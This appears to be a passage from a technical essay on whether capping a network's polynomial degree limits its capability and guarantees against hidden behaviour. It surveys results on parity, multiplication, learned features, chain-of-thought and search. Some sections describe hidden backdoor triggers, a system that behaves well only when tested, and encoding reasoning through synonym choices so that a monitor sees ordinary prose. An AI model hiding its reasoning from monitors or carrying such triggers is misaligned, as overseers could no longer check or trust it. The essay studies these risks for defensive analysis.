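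The barrier concerns learning, not what a transformer can represent. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer whose input is a table showing which points are directly linked. Each layer can multiply three copies of its current table, which triples both the longest path it can detect and the degree of the table's entries in the original links. With L layers, the transformer can therefore correctly determine which points are connected if no two connected points are more than 3^L steps apart. In this design, six layers, the number in Abbe and colleagues' smallest model, would handle distances of up to 729 steps.

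### When a shortcut exists

Random graphs gave a very different result. Abbe and colleagues drew 24 arrows at random among 24 points and asked whether a path led from one point to another. Half the examples had a path of one to four steps, and the other half had none. A transformer reached more than 80% accuracy after about 2,000 iterations.

The model had not learned to follow paths. On graphs made only of cycles, where connected points were at most four steps apart, it always answered "connected" and was right half the time. A simple rule gets about 82% on the original task: answer "not connected" if no arrow leaves the first point or none enters the second, and "connected" otherwise. Almost every time the model answered "not connected", one of these two conditions held.

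Ye and colleagues found a similar failure in two-layer transformers trained on random graphs of 20 points. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs but almost always made mistakes on graphs made of two separate chains of ten points. Two layers are enough for these chains in the simplified design, since the longest path has nine steps. But the training graphs included many paths too long for the network, and training on them favored a shortcut based on how many links each point had. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs with long paths, both simplified and standard transformers learned the general method.

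### Multiplication and two-step questions

Multi-digit multiplication also composes many simple steps. In the product of two four-digit numbers, each of the four middle digits depends on all eight digits of the factors. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to write such products one digit at a time, starting from the units, with no intermediate working. A two-layer model got fewer than 1% of products right, and a 12-layer model did no better. Both models improved early on the outer digits but never on the middle ones.

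A different training method raised the two-layer model's accuracy to 100%. The researchers first included every intermediate calculation in the training examples, then removed a few at each stage until only the question and answer were left. In the resulting model, the first layer combines pairs of digits and the second collects the products needed for each digit of the answer. The ordinary model also learned the task when it was trained to predict the running sum. The difficulty was therefore in learning the computation, since the same small network could carry it out.

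*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication is not a long-range problem. Every step of the schoolbook method uses only two digits and a carry, so the paper attributes the apparent long-range dependency to how the digits are laid out for the model. Multiplication can be both local and long-range, because a series of local steps can produce a digit that depends on every digit of the input.

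These were small models trained for one task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that frontier language models could not look up and add more than a few numbers without writing out their reasoning, with similar results for multiplying a chain of two-by-two matrices. The newer models that multiplied nine-digit numbers correctly in the informal 2026 test may have worked in steps, and Bai and colleagues note that some proprietary models may use tools.

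Models can also fail at very short chains. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-step questions, such as the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. Each model got at least 19 of the 20 right when asked either step alone, but only 11 to 14 when the steps were combined. The models often gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" for the *Hamlet* question, instead of the final one.

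High degree does not explain these errors, because the facts are stored in the model's weights and the answer therefore depends on only a few words of the prompt. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) suggests that training is the cause. Its models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but they could rarely combine the two facts for a held-out group of people. A system can therefore be poor at composing facts even when a degree cap would allow the composition.

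### How much useful deduction is like the cycle task

Everyday deductions often come with evidence that makes the full chain unnecessary. A historian dating a letter can use the handwriting, the paper and the events it mentions, each of which narrows the answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" without working out the year, because her name often appeared near that country's in its training data. The researchers had to exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in that data.

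Independent evidence also protects against mistakes. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) stresses that the chance of completing a chain correctly is the product of the chances at each step. With 99% accuracy per step, a 20-step argument succeeds 82% of the time. If three independent arguments of this kind address the same yes-or-no question, the majority answer is right at least 91% of the time.

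Proofs, program traces and exact arithmetic often lack this redundancy. In multiplication, one wrong carry usually changes the product. Shortcuts may help a mathematician guess which statements are true, but they do not replace checking every step. A low-degree system could therefore be good at forming hypotheses but unable to verify them in a single pass.

The cycle task is an extreme case because its designers removed every partial clue. It shows that a short, simple deduction can be very hard to learn from answers alone, but not how often useful problems have this form. Bai and colleagues' results also leave open how much a cap on degree would limit what a model can do, because four-digit multiplication needs degree at most 8 in the digits of the factors. A cap of 8 would allow four-digit multiplication but could rule out products of longer numbers, which an uncapped model might learn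 to compute if its developers trained it on the intermediate steps.

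## Degree relative to raw inputs and relative to learned features

Four-digit multiplication has degree at most 8 when the inputs are decimal digits, but its degree could be as high as 32 if each digit is written as four bits. A degree cap of 8 might therefore allow the task with digits as inputs and rule it out with bits, so anyone who proposes a cap has to say which inputs it counts. A trained network offers many more choices than digits and bits, because every layer computes new quantities from earlier ones. A model's features are the quantities it computes from its raw input and uses in later computation.

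### Changing the coordinates

Testing whether two 16-bit tokens are equal has degree 32 in their bits. A model can instead represent each token as a one-hot vector, a list of 65,536 numbers with a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else. If uₜ and vₜ are the entries for vocabulary item t in the two tokens' vectors, the sum of uₜvₜ over all t is 1 when the tokens match and 0 when they don't. Each term multiplies two features, so the test has degree 2 in the one-hot features.

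New coordinates that simplify one function can complicate others. Suppose we replace 21 bits with their running parities p₁ = x₁, p₂ = x₁x₂, and so on up to p₂₁. This loses no information, because each bit after the first is the product of two neighbouring running parities. The full parity is p₂₁, so its degree falls from 21 to 1. But every bit after the first rises from degree 1 to degree 2, and the parity of the eleven odd-numbered bits rises from degree 11 to degree 21, because it equals the product of all the running parities.

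*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) proves that if tasks are drawn uniformly from all functions of the bits, every one-to-one recoding gives the same average degree. A recoding only rearranges the list of functions, so any decreases in degree are balanced by increases. Features can therefore lower the degree of useful tasks only because useful tasks are not a random sample of all functions.

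### A cap that every function meets

Every function has degree 1 in itself, so a cap on degree relative to learned features can be trivial. Suppose one feature is 1 when the input is a particular trigger string and 0 otherwise. A system that misbehaves only on that string then has degree 1 in this feature. Most networks meet a cap of 1 because their final layer outputs weighted sums of the values in the layer before it.

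Limiting the number of features doesn't solve this, since one feature is enough to encode the trigger. Fixing the features before choosing the function does help. Weighted sums of 1,000 fixed features form a space of at most 1,000 dimensions, while the functions of 40 bits form a space of about 1.1 trillion. The drawback is that a system with fixed features can't learn new ones.

### Restricting the features

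Restricting every layer to low degree excludes very little, because any computer program can run on circuits whose gates each take at most two inputs, and a yes-or-no function of two inputs has degree at most 2. For example, a circuit can recognise a 64-bit trigger by comparing each bit with the right value and then combining the results in pairs through six layers of AND gates.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) cites a more general argument that any efficiently computable function is a hierarchy of parts that each depend on only a few variables. Neural networks can represent such hierarchies compactly. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) constructs deep networks with d neurons per layer that emulate circuits with about d^1.5 gates per layer, if only a few of the circuit's values are active at once. The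 circuits can have any depth up to a fixed power of their size. A cap on each layer's degree would be restrictive only if the developer also limited the number of layers, since L layers of degree 2 can reach degree 2^L.

A stricter rule would require the features themselves to have low degree in the raw inputs. The degree of a composition is at most the product of the functions' degrees, so this would also cap the output's degree in the raw inputs. For raw bits, this restores the 2^-d guarantee, but it loses much of the benefit of using features. Each entry of a one-hot vector has degree 16 in the token's bits, so the rule would count token equality as degree 32 again. Treating tokens as the raw inputs avoids this problem but permits a single-word trigger.

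The remaining option is to accept only features that match real variables in the world, such as the language of a text or the position of a chess piece. This would exclude a feature that only detects an arbitrary string, but it would still allow some dangerous rules that depend on real variables. For example, whether someone is testing the system is a real variable, and a system that behaves well only during tests can have degree 1 in that variable.

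### What learned features save

Fixing features in advance increases the number of examples a learner needs. Kernel methods compare examples using a similarity rule chosen before training, which amounts to fitting a weighted sum of fixed features. With d input variables, they typically need about d^r examples to learn a polynomial of degree r, because they have to fit weights for about that many products of the variables.

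*Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Wang, Nichani and Lee, 2023) studies targets built from a hidden feature. The feature p is a polynomial of degree k in the d inputs, and the target is a polynomial g of degree q in p. A kernel method needs about d^(kq) examples to learn the target, but a three-layer network can learn it from about d^k. For k = 2 and q = 3, this is d² instead of d⁶, or about 10,000 examples instead of a trillion when there are 100 inputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

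The network learns in two stages. It first fits the best degree-k polynomial to the answers, which is almost exactly a multiple of p. Roughly, this is because p is a sum of many independent pieces, so its values are close to normally distributed. Degree-k polynomials uncorrelated with p are then nearly independent of it, and so have almost no correlation with g(p). In the second stage, the network only has to learn g as a function of a single number, which takes few examples.

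The theorem has several conditions:

- The inputs follow a normal distribution, and degree means ordinary polynomial degree.
- The feature p is a sum of about d pieces of similar size, each depending on its own few directions in the input.
- The average slope of g is not zero. For g(z) = z³ the average slope is 3, but for g(z) = z² - 1 it is zero, and the first stage would find almost no trace of p.
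- The training procedure adjusts one layer at a time.

Like the lower steps of a staircase function, the condition on the slope ensures that the high-degree target has a low-degree component that training can find. The condition on training seems less important. In experiments, Wang and colleagues trained all the adjustable weights together on the cube of a degree-3 feature, so the target had degree 9. With d inputs, for d from 16 to 40, the network needed roughly d³ examples. For 40 inputs, d³ is 64,000, while d⁹ is about 2.6 × 10^14.

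The number of examples needed also depends on how well training extracts the feature. In an earlier paper, *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2023), training needed about d⁴ examples to learn a single quadratic feature because its first stage took only one large gradient step, which extracts the feature weakly. Taking many steps reduces the requirement to about d², the theoretical minimum.

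Useful tasks usually depend on more than one feature. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks* (Fu, Nichani and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network can recover several quadratic features at once from about d⁴ examples. The network can then learn a new function of the same features from a number of examples that depends on how many features there are, but not on d. The proof requires the target to have almost no linear dependence on the features, because otherwise the network might learn only the one combination of features that dominates the answer.

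In *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026) let the number of features grow with the number of inputs, d. Their main example applies a quadratic function to many quadratic features, so it has degree four in the inputs and a kernel method needs about d⁴ examples. With 140 inputs and 11 features, that is about 380 million, while their staged method should need about 230,000. The prediction for the staged method relies on an unproved step, but in experiments with 80 to 140 inputs, the error dropped near the predicted number of examples.

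Even random features can reduce the number of examples needed. In *Towards Understanding Hierarchical Learning*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2020) freeze a random first layer and train a quadratic model on its outputs. The targets are polynomials of degree p that are sums of a few powers, each applied to a weighted sum of the d inputs. The model needs about d^(p/2) examples, with the exponent rounded up, while the best known guarantee for the same model on raw inputs is d^(p-1). For p = 6, this is d³ instead of d⁵. A sixth power is the square of a cube, so the random features can express the cubes and the trained model can square them. If the trained part is a kernel method instead, it needs about d^p examples on either raw inputs or random features.

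Learned features are unnecessary for some targets. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) finds no gap between networks and a standard kernel method on smooth targets, but a large gap on parities. For a sawtooth function built by composing L simple layers, the kernel method needs at least on the order of 4^L examples, while the theoretical minimum grows only as a power of L.

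Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a general principle that they call low-degree compositionality. Depth helps when each new feature has a detectable low-degree correlation with the answer, measured in the features that the network has already learned. They turn this into a simplified training procedure:

1. Multiply the current features together in pairs, weight each product by the label and average over the data.
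2. Keep the few combinations of features that this average picks out most strongly.
3. Expand those combinations with random nonlinear functions to make the next layer's features, and repeat.

This procedure did better than layer-by-layer gradient descent at sorting small photographs into animals and vehicles when data and training time were limited. It is a simplified model of training, so its success doesn't show that large networks learn the same way.

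These results count against a cap on degree in the raw inputs. They describe networks that learn functions of degree 6 or 9 from practical amounts of data. A cap of 3 on degree in the raw inputs would rule out all of these functions, but a cap of 3 on each stage would allow them. However, the theorems cover artificial data and targets with a convenient structure, so they don't show how many useful tasks break down into low-degree stages.

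### Recovering the variables behind the data

A cap can count only features that match real variables only if training finds those variables. Zhang and colleagues prove that a preference for low degree can lead a model to them. In their setting, d hidden yes-or-no variables generate each observation. For a photograph, these might be whether it shows a dog, whether it was taken indoors and whether it was taken at night. The model sees only the photograph and has to answer many questions about it. It can compute d features from the photograph and then answer each question with a function of those features. The preference is for a low sum of the degrees of the features in the raw input and the degrees of the answers in the features.

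For a single question, answering directly from the raw input is always at least as efficient as learning features first. But a model can reuse learned features across many questions, so learning them becomes more efficient once they have lowered the degrees of the answers by a total of more than d², where d is the number of hidden variables. For ten hidden variables, this threshold is 100.

This doesn't yet determine which features the model will learn. Instead of three hidden variables z₁, z₂ and z₃, it could learn z₁, z₁z₂ and z₁z₂z₃, which contain the same information. But a question about z₂ alone has degree 1 in the hidden variables and degree 2 in these alternatives. If questions of low degree in the hidden variables are common enough, the hidden variables give the lowest degree overall. Zhang and colleagues prove that, as the number of questions grows, the features that give the lowest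 overall degree are exactly the hidden variables, apart from their order and possible swaps of yes and no.

The proof assumes that every combination of the hidden variables can occur, and that each observation determines all of them. It also requires some questions to have degree 1, although these can be very rare, and Zhang and colleagues conjecture that they are often unnecessary. Training must also find the exact minimum of total degree, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to do. The architecture also matters, because a network for which different functions are easy may learn a more complicated recoding of the hidden variables.

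The theorem suggests that requiring a small set of features to serve many tasks is a better answer to the triviality problem than limiting the features' degree. The features can still be very complex functions of the raw input, because the computation they require becomes negligible per task as the number of tasks grows. In the theorem, the d features have no room for a trigger detector that serves only one purpose. Real networks may have plenty of room, since Hänni and colleagues show how a layer can represent many more features than it has neurons.

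### What a cap over features guarantees

If the features match real variables and the output has degree at most d in them, the 2^-d guarantee holds when the features are independent and each is active half the time. Real features rarely meet these conditions. One-hot vectors break the guarantee because only one entry can be 1 at a time. For example, token equality has degree 2 in one-hot features, but two random 16-bit tokens match only once in 65,536 times, while the guarantee would require at least one in four.

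A hypothetical assistant has 10,000 features, ten of which are active on any one message. It behaves normally unless a message is in Icelandic, is about beekeeping and mentions a lighthouse. This rule multiplies three features, so it has degree 3. If every set of ten features is equally likely, the rule applies to about one message in 1.4 billion. The table shows how often a rule would apply if it required d particular features to be active.

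| Features needed (d) | Independent, each active half the time | Independent, each active 1% of the time | Ten active out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 3.3 × 10^15 |

Correlations among the topics can change how often such a rule applies. If Icelandic beekeepers often write about lighthouses, ordinary testing might reveal the rule quickly, but if the three topics almost never appear together, it could stay hidden for as long as the system is in use.

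A tester with access to the network's internals could set the features directly instead of waiting for the right message. If each feature were randomly active half the time, 35 trials would expose the degree-3 rule with 99% probability. But each trial would switch on about 5,000 features at once. In the networks that Hänni and colleagues construct, each neuron responds to many features, and the network computes correctly only while few features are active. With thousands active, the tester would mostly see interference.

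Switching on only a few features at a time works better. When features take the values 0 and 1, a polynomial of degree d is determined by its values on settings with at most d active features. The tester can find the constant term by leaving every feature off, the single-feature terms by switching on one feature at a time, and so on. For 10,000 features, capping the degree at 2 leaves about 50 million settings to check, which a computer can do. A cap of 3 leaves about 167 billion. Without a cap, there are about 2.7 × 10^33 ways to choose just ten active features. A cap on degree over features can therefore make exhaustive checking possible even when random testing is impractical. Some settings will match no real message, so the tester must also decide which differences matter.

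A fixed list of features also helps the defender in Christiano and colleagues' trigger game, regardless of how the features are distributed. Rules that compare a degree-2 polynomial in 10,000 yes-or-no features with a cutoff form a class with VC dimension at most about 50 million. If the attacker cannot change the features, a defender with unlimited computing power would therefore almost surely win when the trigger changes far fewer than one in 50 million answers.

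Both methods check how the system combines its features but not how it computes them. The feature for beekeeping might also switch on for one string of random characters. If the system then gave dangerous advice, the combining rule would look harmless, because the fault would lie in a feature with a misleading name. The hand-built network that recognises a phrase by its MD5 hash is an extreme case, because its output has degree 1 in a feature that equals 1 when the hashes match. To rule out such hidden triggers, the tester would need a separate guarantee about how each feature depends on the raw input.

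## Reasoning in steps and searching: high-degree results from low-degree moves

A system can write intermediate results down as text and read them back, rather than keeping them all inside the network. This text is called a chain of thought or a scratchpad. Each step can then build on earlier ones, so a component of low degree can produce answers of very high degree.

To find the parity of n bits, for example, a system can write a running product, starting with y₁ = x₁, then y₂ = y₁x₂, y₃ = y₂x₃, and so on up to yₙ. For the bits -1, +1, -1, -1, it writes -1, -1, +1, -1, and the last value is the parity. Each step after the first multiplies two values that the system can read, so it has degree 2 in those values, but yₙ has degree n in the original bits. Abbe and colleagues show that this scratchpad also lowers the globality degree of parity to 2, and that writing out the path lowers the globality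 degree of the cycle task to 3.

### Learning from worked steps

Written steps also make parity much easier to learn. Suppose the answer is the parity of 10 secret bits among 100. The statistical-query bound implies that gradient descent finds these bits very slowly if the training examples include the answers but not the steps.

Now suppose each training example also shows the running product of the secret bits. The first written value always equals the first secret bit, so the learner can find that bit by comparing the value with each of the 100 input bits. The product of the first two written values always equals the second secret bit, which is one of the remaining 99. Continuing this way, the learner can find all ten bits in at most 955 comparisons, because the written steps let it find them one at a time, which the parity alone does not.

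Wies and colleagues showed in 2022 that recurrent networks can learn parity efficiently if training includes the intermediate results. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extended this to a one-layer transformer. The transformer's chain of thought multiplies the k secret bits in pairs, then multiplies those results in pairs, and so on, in k - 1 steps. Training uses teacher forcing, which means the transformer is given the correct earlier values at every step and has to predict the next one.

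At first, the transformer attends equally to all the earlier values. The gradient for each step includes averages of the product of the correct result and two candidate inputs. This product is 1 in every example if the candidates are the right pair, and otherwise averages close to zero. The first gradient therefore identifies the right pair, and one large update is enough for the network to compute the parity of new inputs almost perfectly. With d input bits, this takes somewhat more than d² examples. The architecture makes the task easier because it can already multiply any two values it attends to, so training only has to find which two.

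Kim and Suzuki also prove that learning from answers alone is harder. They show that no polynomial number of gradient steps is enough with exponentially many examples, but with about d^15 examples they prove only that learning takes more than about d steps. Both results assume that the gradient can contain small errors that hinder learning as much as possible.

The difference was clearer in their experiments, which used 64 input bits, 32 of them secret, and 100,000 examples. A model trained only on answers stayed at chance, while a model with teacher forcing learned the task. Another model received the correct steps as targets but had to compute each one from its own earlier values. It got better at the intermediate values but never at the answer, because the last step is useless unless all the earlier ones are right. Blocking later steps until the earlier ones gave usable results solved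 this.

In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied how many training examples the steps save. They write bits as 0 and 1, so if the input is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the secret positions are 1, 2 and 4, the chain is 0, 1, 0. With 30 input bits, the number of examples a small transformer needed grew exponentially with the number of secret bits when training showed only the answers, but about linearly when it also showed the chain.

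They also prove that about n examples are enough with the chain, ignoring logarithmic factors. Without the chain, training needs a number of examples exponential in k if it makes a fixed number of passes through the data and has less than about nk bits of memory. Even a one-layer transformer can represent these parities in a single forward pass, so the difficulty is learning them. But the theorems cover only a narrow range of k, at most n/(log n)⁴. For 10,000-bit inputs, that limit is below 2, so the theorems apply only to inputs much longer than those in the experiments.

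*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* gives upper bounds on the error on new inputs for the parity of all n bits, where there is no secret subset to find. The bound grows linearly with input length if the model writes the running parities, and exponentially if it answers in one pass. The linear growth holds only if we treat the length-dependent terms in that bound's exponent as constant. Because these are upper bounds, they don't prove that one-pass learning must fail.

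The bounds assume an idealised learner that fits the training data perfectly and whose weight size and sharpness (sensitivity to small changes in the weights) are no greater than those of a particular hand-built network. Ordinary training might not find such a solution. It did in the paper's experiments, where the weights and sharpness were about a hundred times smaller than the hand-built network's. But the experiments covered only functions of degree 1 to 5, and 5 was the highest degree at which training converged.

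### How long the chain has to be

Reasoning steps take time, so a chain much shorter than the input would be valuable. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that no such chain can compute parity in a simplified transformer where each attention head reads only the highest-scoring position.

The proof fixes some of the input bits to values that the attention heads will attend to. Every quantity in the network then depends on at most a constant number of the remaining bits, so fixing a constant number of further bits for each token in the chain determines the whole chain and the answer. If the chain were much shorter than the input, many bits would still be free. But parity isn't determined until every bit is fixed, so the chain must grow in proportion to the input. The same argument doesn't set a minimum chain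 length for AND, because a single 0 determines its value, and one attention head can find that 0 without any chain.

Amiri and colleagues prove similar limits for three other tasks and find chains that come close to them:

| Task | Minimum chain length | Chain that works |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | Order N | Running parity, order N |
| Middle bit of the product of two N-bit numbers | Order N | Method based on the Fourier transform, order N log N |
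| Median of N numbers | Order N | List of the smaller half, order N |
| Whether a path joins two of V points connected by E arrows | Order E log V | Breadth-first search, order E log V |

The limits concern the hardest input of each length, so typical inputs might need shorter chains. They also don't cover transformers with ordinary attention, since Chiang and Cholak's hand-built network computes parity without a chain. It is an open question whether such a network could learn to solve these tasks with a much shorter chain.

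Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parities of up to 500 bits and shortened the chain by leaving out some of the running parities. The models succeeded only if the chain kept at least about every third one. At that spacing, each step multiplies the previous result by three new bits, so it has degree 4. Capping each step at degree 4 would therefore have limited these models very little.

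Errors build up along a written chain, as in any long deduction. If each multiplication in a running product is wrong 0.1% of the time, the answer after 1,000 steps is right only 57% of the time. With one error per million steps, it would be right 99.9% of the time.

A model may also fail on chains longer than those in its training data. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer to follow paths of 6 steps, and it failed on paths of 12 steps in inputs of the same size. They solved this with an inductive scratchpad, which hides all but the latest result and renumbers the positions, so the model receives each step in the same form wherever it comes in the chain. With this method, models trained on parities of up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55 bits, depending on the random seed. Models trained to add numbers of up to 10 digits could handle 18 digits, and with a less natural input format, models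 trained on up to 4 digits could handle 26. The models still fail on long enough inputs, although the intended rule works at any length.

### How reinforcement learning finds the steps

In all these experiments, someone supplied the correct steps. Without them, a scratchpad is not always enough. Abbe and colleagues prove that on the three-strand version of the cycle task, a transformer with a long scratchpad can't do meaningfully better than chance if it starts from random weights and is trained only on the final answer. They conjecture that the same is true of every task with high globality.

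Developers nonetheless train language models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The reward often depends only on the final answer. Several recent papers explain how this can work when the model has already seen some worked examples or can practise on easier problems.

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained transformers to compute the product of d bits. A fraction p of the training examples showed the running product, and the rest gave only the answer. With d = 50 and p = 25%, the model was still at chance after about ten million examples when it always chose the most likely next token.

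But it had already learned the steps. When the researchers sampled tokens according to the model's probabilities, it wrote a full, correct chain a quarter of the time. The rest of the time it guessed, so it was right 62.5% of the time overall.

The model's most likely response was a guess because p, the share of worked examples in its training data, was below one third. The first value in a worked example is always x₁, and a direct answer also equals x₁ half the time by chance. After the model writes x₁, the odds that it continues the chain are therefore p to (1 - p)/2. Continuing is more likely than stopping only if p is above one third, which matches the threshold that Tsilivis and colleagues found in transformers and proved for a simpler model.

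Reinforcement learning quickly makes the chains more common, because a worked chain is always right and a guess is right only half the time. If the model retrains on only its correct answers, the odds of a worked chain double each round. A share of 25% rises to 40%, 57% and then 73%. A share of one in a million reaches half in about 20 rounds, but at first the model must produce about a million answers to get one worked chain. The theorem therefore requires that worked examples not be exponentially rare. Tsilivis and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained Llama language models on mathematics problems.

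Easier problems can help even without worked solutions. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where arrows form two separate chains of n points. Given a starting point, the model has to name the end of that point's chain. It has a slight tendency to follow arrows forwards, but it sometimes jumps to the other chain. Training rewards only the final answer.

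Suppose the model jumps on 10% of steps. The chance of avoiding a jump is 81% over two steps but only 0.5% over fifty. After a jump, the model is about equally likely to reach either end, so on long problems the reward gives almost no evidence of whether following the arrows helps. On short problems, a stronger preference for moving forwards leads to noticeably more correct answers.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer learns in polynomial time to follow arrows from any starting point if a fixed share of its training problems start within a few steps of the end. If every problem takes at least a fixed fraction of n steps, the model's behaviour barely changes until it has trained for a time exponential in n.

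They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on systems of equations of varying difficulty. A model that practised only at level 15 solved 52.9% of new level-15 problems. One that practised at all levels from 1 to 15 solved 96.2%, and one that practised only at levels 1 to 10 solved 91.6%. But practising only on very simple problems did not work.

*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn a sparse parity in a single update if each step is rewarded. If only the final answer earns a reward, the update contains almost no information about which bits the parity depends on. The reward for each step depends on whether it follows correctly from what the model wrote before, so an early mistake doesn't spoil the feedback on later steps.

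Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* that training on easier problems first reduces the number of attempts a model needs to find a correct chain of reasoning. If a model chooses at random among 100 options at each of five steps, it needs about 10^10 attempts to produce one correct chain. If it first masters problems with one step, then two, and so on, each stage takes about 100 attempts, for a total of about 500.

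This requires a way to check the answer at every stage. For a sparse parity, the check would need the parity of the first secret bit, then of the first two, and so on, which are the same values that the worked steps supply. So a curriculum can replace worked solutions when easier problems already exist, as they often do in mathematics, but not when constructing those problems requires knowing the secret.

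### Searching with simple checks

A system can also reach high-degree results by trying many candidates and checking each one. Satisfiability is a standard example. A formula is a list of clauses about true-or-false variables, and each clause requires at least one of up to three conditions to hold, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The problem is to decide whether any assignment of values satisfies every clause.

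A clause with three conditions fails for only one of the eight possible combinations of its variables, so checking it has degree 3 in those variables. Deciding whether a whole formula is satisfiable has much higher degree in the bits that describe the formula. With three variables, there are eight possible three-condition clauses, and each rules out a different one of the eight assignments. If one input bit per clause records whether the formula includes it, the formula is unsatisfiable only when all eight bits are 1, so satisfiability has degree 8, like an AND of eight bits.

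The degree keeps growing with the number of variables. Take the clauses "x₁ is true", "if x₁ is true, so is x₂", and so on up to x₁₀₀, followed by "x₁₀₀ is false". These 101 clauses can't all be satisfied together, but removing any one makes the rest satisfiable. A formula built only from these clauses is therefore unsatisfiable only when it contains all 101, so the degree for such formulas is 101. Considering only these formulas means fixing the inputs for all other clauses, which can't raise the degree, so the general question for 100 variables has degree at least 101.

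A simple search can solve such problems with moves that each involve at most three variables:

1. Choose a value for every variable at random.
2. Go through the clauses until one fails, and flip one of its variables at random.
3. Repeat step 2 up to n times, where n is the number of variables. If some clause still fails, start again.

If a satisfying assignment exists, the current one must differ from it in at least one variable of the failed clause. Each flip therefore moves the search closer to the satisfying assignment with probability at least 1/3. From a start that differs from that assignment in j variables, the search succeeds with probability at least 3^-j. Averaged over random starts, the success probability is at least (2/3)^n.

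For 20 variables, the search therefore needs at most about 3,300 starts on average, compared with 1,048,576 possible assignments. A failed search is evidence but not proof that no solution exists. If there is one, the chance that 15,400 starts all miss it is less than 1%. The number of starts still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and for 100 variables the same bound is about 4 × 10^17.

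Search also makes it harder to predict a system's behaviour from the typical outputs of its components. Suppose one component proposes a million plans and a simple check picks the highest-scoring one. The system may then regularly carry out a kind of plan that the component proposes only once in a million attempts. A tester who looked at a thousand proposals would probably not see that kind of plan.

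### What remains of the guarantee

When combined with written steps or search, a learned component limited to low degree can still help compute parity, check long deductions or solve logic problems, though this takes more time and allows more errors. The argument that a cap reduces capability assumed that the component must do the task itself in one pass. However, the whole system no longer has low degree, so the 2^-d guarantee covers only single steps.

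A system like this can also hide a rare trigger. Suppose it keeps a record of whether every bit so far matches a 40-bit trigger, and updates it with each new bit. Each update is an AND of two values, so it has degree 2. The final record shows whether all 40 bits match, which is a function of degree 40. On a random input, the record changes to "no match" after two bits on average and stays there, so running the whole system on random inputs rarely tests the later steps.

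A tester can learn more by checking each step separately. Each update depends on the record and one new bit, which together have four possible combinations, so 160 tests cover all 40 positions. These tests include the case where the first 39 bits have matched, but the tester has to set it up by writing the earlier part of the chain instead of waiting for the system to produce it.

If the tester knows what every step should compute, these checks can cover the whole system, because the final answer must be right if the first step is right and every later step is right given the one before. This is practical for parity and arithmetic. It is much harder for open-ended reasoning, because nobody has a list of the correct steps, and a step can look harmless by itself. For example, many ordinary tasks involve recording whether two strings match so far.

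Checking steps is also useful only if the written steps produce the answer. A model without a cap on degree might work out the answer inside its network and write an explanation that played no part in producing it. A cap on each pass would prevent this for high-degree functions. If a capped system writes only filler, such as a row of dots, the answer still has low degree in the prompt because the filler adds no information.

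Amiri and colleagues prove a related result for their simplified transformers, which have no degree cap. If the chain of thought contains only dots, the number of tokens needed to compute parity grows faster than any fixed power of the input length. In their experiments with trained transformers, dots also helped much less than running parities did.

These results limit how much a system can compute without writing anything informative, but the system could still hide that information in a code. It might record each running parity by choosing between two synonyms, such as "big" for +1 and "large" for -1, and a monitor who didn't know the code would see only ordinary prose.

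## Giving exact and cryptographic work to external tools

A chain of thought replaces one hard computation with many easy steps, but the model still has to get every step right. It can often avoid this by handing the high-degree computation to ordinary software. The model then only has to recognise what the task needs, write a call to a tool such as a calculator, a Python interpreter or a cryptographic library, and read the result.

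### One call, part by part

Suppose a user downloads a program, pastes the SHA-256 hash listed by its publisher into a message, and asks an assistant whether the file is genuine. The hash is written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The assistant has to decide to call a hashing tool, copy the file's name and the published hash, and compare the published hash with the one the tool computes.

Deciding whether to call the tool requires only low-degree interactions. The 64-character string, the word "download" and the question itself are each evidence for calling it, so the component can add them up. A word like "don't" can reverse a request, which adds a few terms of degree 2 or 3. If the component calls the tool unnecessarily, hashing the file wastes only a fraction of a second.

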